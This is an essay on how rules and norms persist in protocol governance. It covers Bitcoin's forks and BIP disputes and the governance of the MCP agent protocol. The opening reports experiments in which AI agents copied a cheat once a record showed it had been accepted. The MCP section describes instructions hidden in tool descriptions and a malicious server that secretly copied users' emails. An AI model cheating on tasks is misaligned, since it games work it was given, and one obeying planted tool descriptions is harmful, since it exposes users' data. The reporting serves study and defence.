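Official status mattered, as it had in Zucker's experiment. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The timing of an honest agent's warning also mattered. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat was acceptable, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had already been accepted.

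The cheating spread easily but didn't persist well when a new agent took over. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

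### How far laboratory norms resemble protocol norms

In the laboratory, a generation lasts minutes, and the participants are usually strangers with little reason to care what happens to the group. Engineers choose whether to join and may work together for decades. The experiments can therefore show that people pass on norms they didn't choose, but not to what extent the IETF's norms last because newcomers copy them or because the IETF attracts people who already agree with them.

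The norm in the dark-room experiment most resembles a norm of conduct, such as humming instead of voting at the IETF, because newcomers could ignore the large estimates and lose little except perhaps the others' approval. Zucker's result suggests that humming has lasted partly because an IETF chair holds an office with written guidance and predecessors who also used humming.

Design rules usually have stronger support because breaking them carries a penalty. A mail server that invents its own commands can't deliver mail, just as an agent that picks the wrong letter loses points. Experiments without such a penalty probably underestimate how long a protocol's format will last. But the penalty protects only what other people's software depends on. It keeps SMTP's commands in place, but it doesn't give a company any reason to run its own mail server. Running one's own server, which is part of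 email's openness, is more like the exaggerated estimates, because each newcomer can see that another choice would be easier.

The figures for committed minorities are even harder to apply to protocols, because every agent in those experiments had the same weight. Google and Microsoft are only two of the many organisations that run mail servers, but they can change what other senders do.

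## Bitcoin and the power to refuse changes

Google can set rules for people who send email because it can refuse their messages. In Bitcoin, anyone who runs a full node, a computer that stores the ledger and checks every entry, can refuse entries too.

The ledger is a chain of blocks, each a batch of transactions. Miners add a block about every ten minutes, and each full node checks it against the rules, such as the limit on how many new coins the miner may create. A node discards any block that breaks a rule, however much computing power the miner used to make it. When two valid chains compete, nodes follow the one that took more computing work to produce.

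### Why some changes need nearly everyone

A soft fork tightens the rules without requiring the owners of old nodes to do anything. Suppose the rules allow blocks of up to 1 megabyte (MB), and miners with 60% of the computing power start rejecting any block over 0.5 MB. Old nodes accept the smaller blocks because these are also under 1 MB. The majority's chain grows faster than the other miners' chain, so old nodes follow it and the tighter rule takes effect.

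If the same miners raised the limit to 2 MB instead, old nodes would reject the first block over 1 MB and everything built on it. This is a hard fork, and it splits the currency in two unless nearly everyone upgrades in time. A soft fork can cause a split too if only a minority of miners support it, because upgraded nodes then reject the majority's blocks.

Anyone can write a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP). *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (Notland, Nowostawski and Li, 2023) traces the format back to the internet's RFCs, by way of the Python programming language. Volunteer editors number and publish the proposals, but a number doesn't mean approval. A few maintainers decide which code goes into Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software. They can't make anyone run it, since the software deliberately has no automatic updates. Bitcoin Core contributors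 called the freedom to run any software the "primary safeguard against coercion" in a statement on the network's rules (Bitcoin Core, 2025).

Notland and colleagues studied 34 rule changes in Bitcoin and its offshoot Bitcoin Cash between 2009 and 2022, using about 1,700 proposals, discussion threads and days of chat logs. They describe power as divided among four roles, which one person can hold at once: developers propose rules, full nodes check whether blocks obey them, miners enforce them by producing blocks, and users choose which nodes to rely on.

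### What the founder fixed

Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper described "a peer-to-peer electronic cash system" that would let people pay each other online without a bank. In early 2009, Nakamoto complained that people had to trust central banks not to debase their currencies. Bitcoin's first block contains a newspaper headline from that January about a second bailout for banks.

Nakamoto limited the supply to 21 million coins. Miners received 50 new coins for each of the first 210,000 blocks, which took about four years, and the reward halves every 210,000 blocks. The total is 210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million. Nakamoto also chose proof of work, in which miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. In the 2008 paper, Nakamoto called this "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", assuming that people would mine on ordinary computers.

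In June 2010, Nakamoto wrote that the core design had been "set in stone" since the first release, but later that year added a rule limiting blocks to 1 MB. Notland and colleagues found that Nakamoto made such changes without discussion, so the custom of negotiating over every rule began with other people.

The difference between the two kinds of fork protects the supply cap well. Raising the cap would require a hard fork, and those who would have to agree to it include coin owners, who would lose from the extra supply.

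### How 64 miners could have attacked Bitcoin

Bitcoin's security depends on no single miner controlling most of the computing power. A miner with a majority can pay for something, receive it, and then publish a longer chain in which the payment never happened. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Alyssa Blackburn and colleagues examined how often anyone could have made this "51% attack" before bitcoin's price reached one dollar.

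People can use as many Bitcoin addresses as they like, so the researchers first had to work out which addresses belonged to the same user. Two of their four methods used strings of characters that the mining software generated. Strings from the same user were related, though they looked meaningless. The other two relied on users' careless habits, such as paying for one transaction from several addresses.

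To check the results, Blackburn and colleagues searched forums for posts in which people had identified their own addresses. Their methods linked 2,978 of 2,982 address pairs that belonged to the same person and kept apart 13,221 of 13,308 pairs that belonged to different people. However, people who publish their addresses may be easier to trace than people who hide them, so the methods may have worked less well on secretive miners.

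The 64 largest miners produced about 2.7 million coins, or 12.7% of all the bitcoin that will ever exist. Blackburn and colleagues contrast the number of these miners with an earlier estimate of 75,000 participants, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 64 are only those who mined most of the coins. Thousands of people with small holdings had also joined by early 2011.

Computing power was even more concentrated at any given moment. Excluding Nakamoto, who dominated mining for most of 2009, single miners won six or more blocks in a row about as often as they would in a network of five equally powerful miners. The chance that any one miner wins all of the next six blocks is 1 in 3,125 in a network of five equal miners, compared with about 1 in a billion in a network of 64.

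Blackburn and colleagues count 28 miners besides Nakamoto who at some point produced most of the blocks in a run of at least six. That probably overstates the number who could have attacked, since a miner with only 30% of the computing power would win six blocks in a row about twice a month by chance. The evidence is stronger for one miner, among the first to use graphics processors, who could have attacked during five separate six-hour periods in early October 2010. The researchers found no sign that this miner or anyone else attacked.

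### Altruism or self-interest?

Blackburn and colleagues tested one explanation with 832 volunteers in an online game. Up to eight anonymous players take turns either passing, which makes the prize grow, or taking a larger payoff for themselves, which ends the game.

Suppose each pass doubles the prize and taking triples the player's own payoff. The eighth player gets 384 by taking and 256 by passing, so a player who cares only about money takes. The seventh can predict this, so they do better to take 192 than to pass and get 128. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first player, who should take 3.

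Few people played that way. Only 8.7% of first players took the money, compared with 16.7% in a version with the same payoffs where two people alternated. Even in the last round, about 65% passed, although this reduced their own payoff and nobody could return the favour. Quadrupling the payoffs made no difference.

Blackburn and colleagues conclude that Bitcoin's early success rested on "a small group of altruistic founders". The game shows that many people will give up some money to avoid spoiling things for a group of strangers, but it's weak evidence about the miners, who had different incentives. The second-largest miner produced 188,150 coins in this period, and a successful attack could have made any the miner hadn't sold worthless.

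Attackers also had little to gain. An attacker can reverse their own payments but can't take other people's coins, and the first known purchase with bitcoin, two pizzas for 10,000 coins, wasn't until May 2010. Some miners may not even have noticed that they could attack. Blackburn and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other reasons for the miners' restraint. A better test would be to study miners who had sold nearly all their coins before they had a chance to attack, because self-interest gave them much less reason to hold back.

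### Changing the rules without a founder

By 2011 Nakamoto had stopped taking part, and Gavin Andresen had taken over as lead developer. The first coordinated rule change came in 2012, when developers had three competing designs for a new type of payment. Miners often combine their computing power in pools and share the rewards, and the operator of the largest pool represented about a third of the network. The operator didn't want to be first to adopt the developers' favourite design because the developers were still finding bugs in it. They postponed the change from February to April, by which time over 55% of recent blocks signalled support.

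Concentrated power was useful in an emergency. In March 2013, a new version of Bitcoin Core accidentally split the chain because some nodes accepted a block that others rejected. Developers asked the mining pools to go back to the old version, and one operator offered to restore the old version's majority "single handedly". Going back was the quicker solution because many users, including Mt. Gox, the largest exchange at the time, were still running the old software.

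Miners could also lose money by ignoring the nodes. When a stricter signature rule took effect in 2015, miners with about half of the network's mining power were extending blocks without fully checking them, though they had signalled that they would enforce the rule. Upgraded nodes rejected their invalid blocks, and several large miners lost over $50,000 in income.

### The block size conflict

The conflict over block size was harder to settle because people disagreed about what Bitcoin was for. If a typical transaction takes 500 bytes, a 1 MB block holds 2,000 of them. With one block about every ten minutes, that is a little over three transactions a second. Some participants wanted larger blocks so that many more people could make cheap payments. Others feared that larger blocks would make full nodes so expensive to run that ordinary users would have to rely on companies to check that blocks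 followed the rules.

Early developers were on both sides of the dispute. Andresen wanted larger blocks, while Pieter Wuille and Gregory Maxwell supported Segregated Witness (SegWit), which Wuille had helped design. In April 2015 Andresen said, "I may just have to throw my weight around," but he had no way to do so. One proposal for larger blocks, BIP100, had signals of support in over 60% of recent blocks but needed 75%.

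SegWit put signatures in a separate part of the block that old nodes don't see. Blocks could then hold more data while still appearing to old nodes to obey the 1 MB limit, so SegWit needed only a soft fork. But its developers had decided to activate it only when 95% of blocks signalled support, which allowed miners with just over 5% of the computing power to stop it. It was still not active well into 2017.

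An anonymous developer then published BIP-148. From 1 August 2017, nodes running it would reject any block that didn't signal support for SegWit. If enough users and exchanges ran it, miners who refused to signal would earn coins that few people accepted. Wuille and Maxwell both wanted SegWit but opposed the plan, which Wuille called "unnecessarily risky".

Companies and miners with about 80% of the computing power had meanwhile agreed on a compromise called SegWit2x, which would activate SegWit first and enlarge blocks through a hard fork later. They adopted a lower threshold for forcing the other miners to signal and reached it on 20 July. SegWit took effect on 24 August. The hard fork won too little support from the wider community, and its backers cancelled it.

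Some of those who wanted larger blocks left on 1 August and started Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency with the same history up to that day. After this hard fork, everyone who had owned bitcoin held the same number of coins on both chains.

### What BIP-148 showed about developers

Notland and colleagues treat BIP-148 as evidence that Bitcoin Core's developers don't control the rules, because outsiders forced SegWit through by a method that leading developers had advised against. The developers didn't control the method, but SegWit itself came from them, so BIP-148 didn't impose a rule they opposed. It's also hard to tell how much the miners were responding to BIP-148 and how much to their own compromise, since both pushed towards the same result in the same weeks.

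In a survey in *SoK* of how blockchains make decisions, Kiayias and Lazos (2022) describe governance by discussion outside the chain as the most centralised form, with core developers or trusted contributors making most decisions. This is compatible with Notland and colleagues' account because the two describe different kinds of power. Many groups can block a change to Bitcoin's rules, but only a few people can design one that others will trust. Notland and colleagues found that only six people commented on the code page for the 2015 signature rule, making ten comments in all, and anyone who wasn't an expert in cryptography had to trust their judgment.

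Under SegWit's 95% threshold, one medium-sized pool could have blocked a change that most users wanted, so it goes too far to conclude that the concentration of mining has no noticeable effect on who decides. Miners who disagree with their pool's operator can move to another pool, but only if they notice what the operator is doing.

### The dispute over storing data

A Bitcoin transaction can carry other data besides payments. For years Bitcoin Core by default limited the part meant for this, known as OP_RETURN, to 83 bytes. This was a relay policy, so a node with the limit wouldn't pass on a transaction that exceeded it but would still accept a block that contained one. People found ways around the limit, and from 2022 they used another part of the transaction to store images.

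In June 2025 the maintainers accepted a change that effectively removed the limit, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* (2025). The Bitcoin Core release notes for version 30.0 list the new default as 100,000 bytes and explain how to restore the old one.

According to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin community is divided over Core devs’ statement on transaction relay*, 31 developers signed the contributors' statement defending the new approach. They accepted that it might lead to more non-financial uses, but considered censorship resistance one of Bitcoin's core principles. Opponents thought the approach would fill the ledger with junk and expose node operators to legal trouble if somebody stored illegal material.

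Many opponents moved to Bitcoin Knots, rival node software that the long-time developer Luke Dashjr maintains. *Revert OP_RETURN Policy Changes in Bitcoin Core v0.30*, a user's request to undo the change, put Knots at about 18–20% of nodes. Node counts are poor evidence of how many people agree, because one person can run many nodes.

Both camps claimed the founder's support. Opponents of data storage cited a 2010 post, quoted in *The BIP-110 Debate*, in which Nakamoto wrote that "messages should not be recorded in the block chain". Supporters cited Nakamoto's plan for transaction fees to replace new coins as the miners' income, since people who store data pay fees too. They could also have cited the newspaper headline that Nakamoto included in the first block.

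### BIP-110 and its failure

*Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025), or BIP-110, proposed adding data limits to Bitcoin's consensus rules. It credits Dashjr with the original draft. For one year, nodes would reject blocks containing new OP_RETURN outputs over 83 bytes or most other single pieces of data over 256 bytes. Even a highly compressed image needs more than 256 bytes.

Ohm's main argument was that someone who stores an image pays one fee to one miner, but everyone who runs a full node has to download the image, and many keep it indefinitely. This is a reasonable complaint, although the proposed remedy was limited. Ohm conceded that people could still split up their data or disguise it, and hoped that the extra expense and a clear message would discourage them.

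The activation plan resembled BIP-148. The new rules would start early if 55% of blocks signalled support. Otherwise, from August 2026, nodes running BIP-110 would reject all blocks that didn't signal support.

That happened on 8 August, when just under 2.5% of blocks were signalling. The next day Murch (2026), an editor of the proposals, reported in *BIP 110* that the supporters' chain had gained two blocks while the main chain had gained 134. One supporter objected that about 18,000 nodes were enforcing the new rules. But nodes can only refuse blocks, and hardly anyone was producing blocks that these nodes would accept.

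The editors then argued about how to record the failure. In *BIP 110*, the developer jonatack (2026) first suggested listing the proposal as "Deployed" before marking it "Closed", because people had run the software. Maxwell wanted it closed at once and warned against treating the editors as an authority, since their collection of proposals "is emphatically not the governance of bitcoin". The editors closed it on 10 August.

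Dashjr had been one of those editors. In March he had approved and accepted an update to BIP-110 so quickly that, according to the discussion page *BIP-110* (2026), Murch had no time to suggest improvements. Dashjr's control over the document did not persuade miners to support the proposal.

BIP-148 had the same basic design, but in 2017 most miners were already committed to activating SegWit and could reasonably fear that users and exchanges would leave them behind. In 2026 few miners believed the threat. A group of users can pressure miners only if the miners expect the buyers of their coins to follow that group.

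The dispute also showed a limit to the power to refuse changes. Bitcoin Core's maintainers could change the relay default without signals from miners, because it wasn't one of the rules that make a block valid. Users could restore the old limit or install Knots, but anyone who upgraded Bitcoin Core without changing the setting got the new limit. Maintainers have considerable power over such defaults, though they can't impose a new rule on blocks.

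### Leaving by starting another chain

BIP-110's supporters were left with a chain that added blocks very slowly. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks, and their chain had kept the difficulty set for the whole network. In *Draft BIP*, a proposal published in November 2026, Dashjr estimates that only 0.15% of the earlier computing power remained. At that rate, 2,016 blocks would take about 25 years (two weeks divided by 0.0015).

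The group therefore made a hard fork that replaced Nakamoto's puzzle with one that existing mining machines can't solve. Dashjr insists that this chain is the real Bitcoin and calls the other one "Spamcoin". His side abandoned one of Nakamoto's basic technical choices to defend what it regards as Nakamoto's purpose. The first block under the new puzzle must contain a newspaper headline, as Nakamoto's first block did.

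Forks give dissenters a way out that email users and domain owners don't have. Dissenters can easily copy the software and the entire ledger, and they keep their coins. But they can't copy the exchanges, shops and other users who made those coins valuable, so it's hard to attract users to a new chain, as it is to a rival DNS root. A new chain with few miners is also easier to attack. This is why most people who lose an argument over Bitcoin's rules stay, and the option of leaving protects a minority's property much better than its influence over the rules.

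### What changed around the rules

| Founder's choice | The rule on the main chain in December 2026 | What changed around it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 21 million coins | Unchanged | Companies hold many of the coins for other people |
| Proof of work | Unchanged | Pools and specialised machines replaced home computers |
| A block about every ten minutes | Unchanged | Many small payments take place outside the ledger |
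| Blocks of up to 1 MB, from 2010 | Looser since SegWit | People compete for the space, some of them to store data |
| Addresses instead of names | Unchanged | Researchers can link many addresses to one owner |

Bitcoin's rules require miners to do computing work but don't limit how much one miner or pool can do. Miners with cheaper electricity or better machines earn more from the same puzzle, and pools give their members a steadier income than mining alone. As a result, "one-CPU-one-vote" no longer described mining after a few years, although the rule behind it never changed.

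Custodians, companies that hold coins for customers, weakened another part of the design. Nakamoto wanted people to be able to pay without trusting a financial institution, but many owners now trust one to hold their bitcoin. These customers have a claim on the company and usually don't run nodes, so in a split the company chooses which chain to support. They can also lose all their deposits, as many feared when Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014. Since January 2024, Americans have also been able to buy shares in funds that hold bitcoin directly, which lets them profit from its price without using the network.

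The ways people use bitcoin also changed. Blackburn and colleagues found that the earliest miners' forum posts were more often about compiling the software and connecting to the network, while people who joined from mid-2010 wrote more about buying and selling. Since then, many owners have come to treat bitcoin as savings. Researchers can't tell from the ledger how far this has gone, because a purchase looks much like a transfer between two accounts of the same person. But the founder's rules probably encouraged it. A fixed supply gives people a reason to hold coins and wait for the price to rise, and limited space in each block makes small payments expensive when demand is high.

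### What lasted in words, rules and use

People on every side still quote Nakamoto and say that nobody should control Bitcoin. The idea of money outside government control has lasted better than that of everyday electronic cash. When the supporters of Bitcoin Cash left Bitcoin, they put "cash" in the new name.

Bitcoin's rules have lasted unusually well. On the main chain, the supply cap, the mining puzzle and the ten-minute block target are the same as in 2009, and SegWit loosened the block size limit in a way that old nodes could accept. It's harder to say how much of this is due to Nakamoto's influence. Nakamoto stated the norm against changing the core design but changed rules unilaterally, and later participants established the power to refuse changes by defeating proposals. Owners would have a strong reason to defend the supply cap even if they had never heard of Nakamoto. The cap may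 face a harder test from about 2032, when miners will receive less than one new coin per block and will depend much more on fees.

Anyone with a modest computer can still check the whole ledger, hold coins without a bank and send them without asking permission, and for users this is the most important part of the design. People who keep their coins with an exchange or own shares in a Bitcoin fund have given up most of that independence. They rely on the company's node, if it runs one, to refuse invalid blocks.

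## Who sets the rules of AI agent protocols

Two people have the final say over the rules of MCP, the protocol that connects AI agents to tools and data, and they can keep that power for life. No person or company has such power over Bitcoin's rules. Eight companies hold all but one of the board seats at the foundation that has housed MCP since December 2025.

### One tool call from start to finish

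Without a shared protocol, developers may have to write separate connecting code for every pair of agent and tool. With 10 agents and 50 tools, that could mean 500 pieces of code. If they all support MCP, developers only have to add that support 60 times, once for each agent and tool.

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant. Inside the host, a client connects to a server, a small program that offers some service's functions as "tools". Suppose Priya asks her assistant to find an hour on Thursday when she and Tom are both free.

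1. The client asks the calendar company's server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives this list to the AI model, together with Priya's request.
3. The model picks a tool for finding free time and writes out a call with the two names and the date.
4. The host checks whether its settings allow the call, and may ask Priya to approve it.
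5. The client sends the call to the server in JSON-RPC, a standard format for requests and replies.
6. The server checks that Priya has access, looks up both calendars and returns the free hours.
7. The host passes the result to the model, which answers Priya or calls another tool to book the meeting.

The model chooses tools by reading descriptions that the server's owner wrote, so a malicious owner can hide instructions in them. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that a description can explain how to use a tool without showing that using it is safe or authorised. Much of the protection therefore depends on the host in step 4.

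Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers requests from one agent to another. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) summarises the difference as MCP concerning what an agent can do and A2A concerning which agent can handle a task. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities. Priya's assistant could read the card of an airline's agent, ask it to rebook a flight and receive progress updates. The airline's agent doesn't have to reveal its instructions or tools, which protects the airline's secrets but makes it harder to find out what went wrong.

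When MCP moved to the foundation in December 2025, Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers. The February 2026 count found over 70,000 potential servers and more than 170,000 tools. The two counts probably used different definitions, so they don't show that MCP grew sevenfold in two months. Both measure what developers offer, not how often anyone uses it. But most of the widely used assistants support MCP, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

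### From one company's project to a foundation

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, started supporting it in March 2025, when Anthropic still controlled it alone. The project had no formal governance until that summer. On 8 July, *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed a hierarchy of maintainers. David Soria Parra works at Anthropic and is now one of the two lead maintainers. On 31 July, the project's blog announced the new structure and a process for proposing changes, based on those of the programming languages Python and Rust (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

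On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project, and A2A joined in August 2026. Anthropic's chief product officer said the donation would keep MCP "open, neutral, and community-driven".

The donation hardly affected who runs the protocol. "For the project and its governance itself, little has actually changed," Soria Parra said four months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). He meant to reassure people that MCP was still a grassroots project, but his statement also means the people who had the final say before the donation kept it.

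### What the lead maintainers can do

The table gives the main powers under the Model Context Protocol governance rules as they stood on 3 December 2026.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes to one part of the project | That part's maintainers | A majority of core maintainers, or a lead maintainer |
| Changes to the specification | Core maintainers, by vote | A lead maintainer |
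| Appointing or removing a core maintainer | Lead maintainers | Nobody else |
| Changes to the governance rules | Two thirds of core maintainers, but only if a lead maintainer proposes the change | LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company |

Only MCP's two leads can start a change to make it more accountable, but they need other core maintainers' votes to complete it. Bucknall and colleagues are therefore only partly right that two people alone can decide this. An amendment needs six votes from the eight core maintainers, who include the leads, so even if both leads vote for it, they need four of the other six. This check on the leads is limited because they can remove core maintainers who disagree with them.

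The rules have no procedure for removing a lead whose decisions are unpopular. Under the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which defines each role, anyone may lose a role for misconduct or long inactivity "following appropriate review", but the ladder doesn't specify who would review a lead. If a lead leaves, the remaining lead picks the successor. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-inventor of MCP, has stepped down as a lead, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky was joining Soria Parra as a lead.

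Anyone can contribute, but only members can submit edits to the specification directly. Becoming a member takes two to three months of steady work and the support of existing participants. Reaching the core group by the usual route takes at least 14 months and an invitation, although the leads can appoint someone sooner.

Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and MCP's written rules require them to put the project ahead of their employer. But Bucknall and colleagues found that all the lead and core maintainers worked for the eight companies at the top of the AAIF. The rules also require candidates for maintainer to show that they agree with MCP's direction. Choosing successors who already share a project's values helps preserve those values.

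### Eight platinum seats

The AAIF's Governing Board controls the foundation's budget and decides which projects besides MCP to accept, and its Technical Committee reviews those projects and advises on good practice. The AAIF doesn't vote on MCP's specification. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no member can set the direction alone, and that each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

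Companies get influence over the foundation by paying for it. The Agentic AI Foundation price list from October 2026 gives these terms for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

- **Platinum:** $350,000, with a guaranteed board seat. The list marks this level as "not available".
- **Gold:** $200,000, with a vote for one board seat that all gold members share.
- **Silver:** $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees, with no board seat.
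- **Associate:** free for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies, with no vote.

The charter caps platinum membership at eight, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held those places since the launch. Another company can become a platinum member only if one of them leaves or the foundation raises the cap. The Technical Committee consists of one appointee from each of the eight. An Agentic AI Foundation list shows Anthropic's representative as the committee's chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. Both are also MCP maintainers.

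When Bucknall and colleagues read the charter on 6 October 2026, it also provided for a three-year "startup period", during which any platinum member that had contributed a founding project could veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher platinum cap and the admission of other projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had this veto. If the period began at the launch, it will end in December 2028, but the platinum members will still have eight of the nine board seats.

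Ordinary members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) can do more than the distribution of board seats suggests. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that seven working groups are open to members at every level and that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings. Another AAIF article says members can propose groups, chair them and nominate people to committees. But the groups only make proposals, and the board and the Technical Committee decide whether to act on them. By May 2026 the AAIF had 190 members. TechIntelPro lists Consumer Reports among the associate members, so at least one consumer organisation can take part in discussions but can't vote.

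### How other projects share authority

Some of this is normal for open-source software. Bucknall and colleagues compare MCP with Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, and PyTorch, a library for building AI models. Like MCP, both belong to Linux Foundation funds with paying members. The table also includes the IETF, where a committee drawn by lot appoints the leaders.

| | MCP | Kubernetes | PyTorch | IETF |
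|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Two lead maintainers | A seven-member steering committee | A lead maintainer | The IESG and the IAB |
| Term | Life | Two years | No fixed term | Usually two years |
| How others can remove them | No procedure for unpopular decisions | Contributors can vote them out at an election | A large majority of core maintainers | A recall committee drawn by lot |
| Foundation's limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None | Has no company members |
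| Foundation board seats for everyone else | One | Up to ten | One for every three gold members, up to three for silver, and two others | Has no company members |

PyTorch is the most useful comparison because it also has a leader without a fixed term. Its core maintainers can remove that leader, and its foundation gives smaller members more board seats. Under that rule, the AAIF's 18 founding gold members would have had six seats instead of one. Unlike the fund that houses Kubernetes, the AAIF doesn't list neutrality as a value in its charter or have a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it.

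Bucknall and colleagues worry that a lead could favour their employer's products, block features that help competitors, or reject a security measure the employer dislikes, though they don't accuse anyone at MCP of abusing their authority. Nobody outside the core group could do much if that happened.

### Two early choices that are hard to reverse

MCP's first security problems came soon after its release. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the protocol may be building up a security debt, meaning weaknesses that become harder to fix as more software depends on them.

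One example is how a server identifies the application contacting it. Normally, developers register an application with a service in advance. MCP clients often connect to servers they have never used before, so the March 2025 specification relied on a method that let them register themselves on first contact. Many server developers didn't know how to implement it safely. Zhou and colleagues tested real servers that used authorisation and found registration flaws in 96.6% of them. Some let attackers intercept the codes that grant access.

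In November 2025, MCP's maintainers adopted a different method, in which an application publishes its details at a web address for servers to read. They kept self-registration as a fallback because, after only eight months, too much existing software depended on it for them to switch it off. Websites and networks had the same difficulty moving to HTTPS and IPv6, but over decades.

The other example concerns servers that run on the user's own computer. The host starts such a server by running a command from its configuration file, and MCP's official software passes that command to the operating system without checking it. In April 2026 the company OX Security warned that anyone who can alter the file can run any program. One proposed remedy was to restrict hosts to starting verified servers, each described in a published manifest.

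Anthropic replied that this wasn't a flaw in MCP, because the protocol treats configuration files as trustworthy, and that the host's developers should add safeguards. The project then updated its security policy to make this clear. The reply is reasonable if users write their own configuration files, but less convincing if they copy them from a website or another program writes them. SMTP's designers similarly assumed that mail servers could be trusted, which stopped being safe when strangers joined the network.

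The proposed remedy would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest. Anthropic may have rejected it for other reasons, but this disruption would make the same proposal harder to accept each year.

Attackers have already exploited users' trust in MCP servers. Someone published an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, released 15 versions that worked properly, and then secretly added code that copied users' emails to an outside address. MCP's official registry has postponed scanning servers' code until a later version of the registry.

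Bucknall and colleagues say they haven't measured a security debt in MCP. Both examples show that a change would now break other people's software, but not that it would be impossible. Bucknall and colleagues suggest borrowing three measures from the history of HTTPS: free tools for checking servers, warnings when an agent connects to an unverified server, and certification requirements from large customers.

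### Rules that came before a community

Gamba and colleagues focus more on who was present when people wrote the rules. Volunteers maintained the main ad-blocking list for five years before an industry programme began setting terms for acceptable adverts. Spam blocklists ran for eight years before M3AAWG, an industry anti-abuse group, appeared. MCP's release, its move to a foundation, the choice of board members and the adoption of formal governance all happened within about two years. On their account, MCP's governing institution was in place before the community had any period of governing the protocol itself.

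Ad blockers are an example of why it matters who sets the rules. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Extensions could no longer inspect and cancel each request as it happened. They had to submit their blocking rules in advance, and Google limited how many they could use. The lists of blocking rules that volunteers maintain didn't change, but Chrome could no longer apply them in full, while Firefox kept the old system and still could. Even without an explicit ban, a protocol for AI agents could similarly determine what people can ask their agents to do.

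The history supports the claim about timing. Outsiders contributed code and ideas from the start, but Anthropic had the final say until it wrote the rules. It's less clear that a longer informal period would have helped. The blocklists had an informal period of eight years, and large companies still took over most spam filtering.

Membership level determines seats on the AAIF's board, but MCP's own maintainers decide on proposals to change the protocol. Gamba and colleagues also get this rule wrong, writing that membership level decides the outcome of those proposals. The practical difference is small while all of the maintainers work for the eight platinum companies, but it affects the remedy, because giving user groups seats on the AAIF's board wouldn't give them a vote on the specification.

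Their own proposals go further by giving user and public-interest representatives formal standing and a way to challenge specification changes that would harm users. They also want outside parties to be able to read the record of what an agent did. Kang and Diponegoro found that MCP's replies contain some of the information needed for such a record, but that the protocol doesn't require a log that would reveal tampering.

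Even with these changes, the companies that host most people's agents would still choose which servers those agents can reach. OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse a server that follows every rule in the specification, much as Google can reject a correctly formatted email. Gamba and colleagues think there is still time to act, because the choices in MCP are recent and not yet entrenched.

### The maintainers' case

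According to the proposal that set out the Model Context Protocol's contributor roles, limiting the number of core maintainers keeps the technical vision coherent as the project grows. Work the core maintainers can't handle goes to maintainers and working groups. The overcomplicated OSI standards support the argument for keeping the core group small.

They also want to move quickly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal on succession and amendments sets a five-day comment period for changes to the governance rules. It rejects a 30-day period because the core maintainers already meet every two weeks. Five days is enough for people whose employers pay them to work on MCP, but a volunteer or a consumer group could easily miss the comment period.

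The maintainers point to open contribution too. They record their decisions and reasons where others can read them. The small group has also paid attention to security. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer, said in April 2026 that security and authentication had been among the most actively changing parts of the specification over the previous year.

Supporters of the AAIF say that neutral ownership brought competitors together. Nalley's main example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and launched it on 26 January 2026. Nalley says the move to the AAIF made this possible, but that's doubtful, because the launch came only seven weeks after the donation and OpenAI had supported MCP since March 2025. Xiong and colleagues also welcome neutral governance so early in a protocol's life, because it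 helps protect against incompatible systems. Seven of the eight authors work for Microsoft, a platinum member of the AAIF.

Coherence and speed are good reasons to have few decision-makers, but they don't justify letting MCP's leads serve for life with no way to vote them out. PyTorch has one person in charge, and its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt a similar rule without slowing down.

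### Is forking a real option?

The licence allows dissatisfied contributors to fork MCP by copying it and developing their own version. The fork would need another name because the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, but that would be a minor obstacle.

Attracting users would be much harder. If the new version used different messages, existing servers wouldn't understand it, and few developers would rewrite their servers for a client with no users. Bucknall and colleagues add that the companies most able to back a competitor already support MCP through the AAIF. Bitcoin's dissenters had a similar problem, although they kept their coins when they left.

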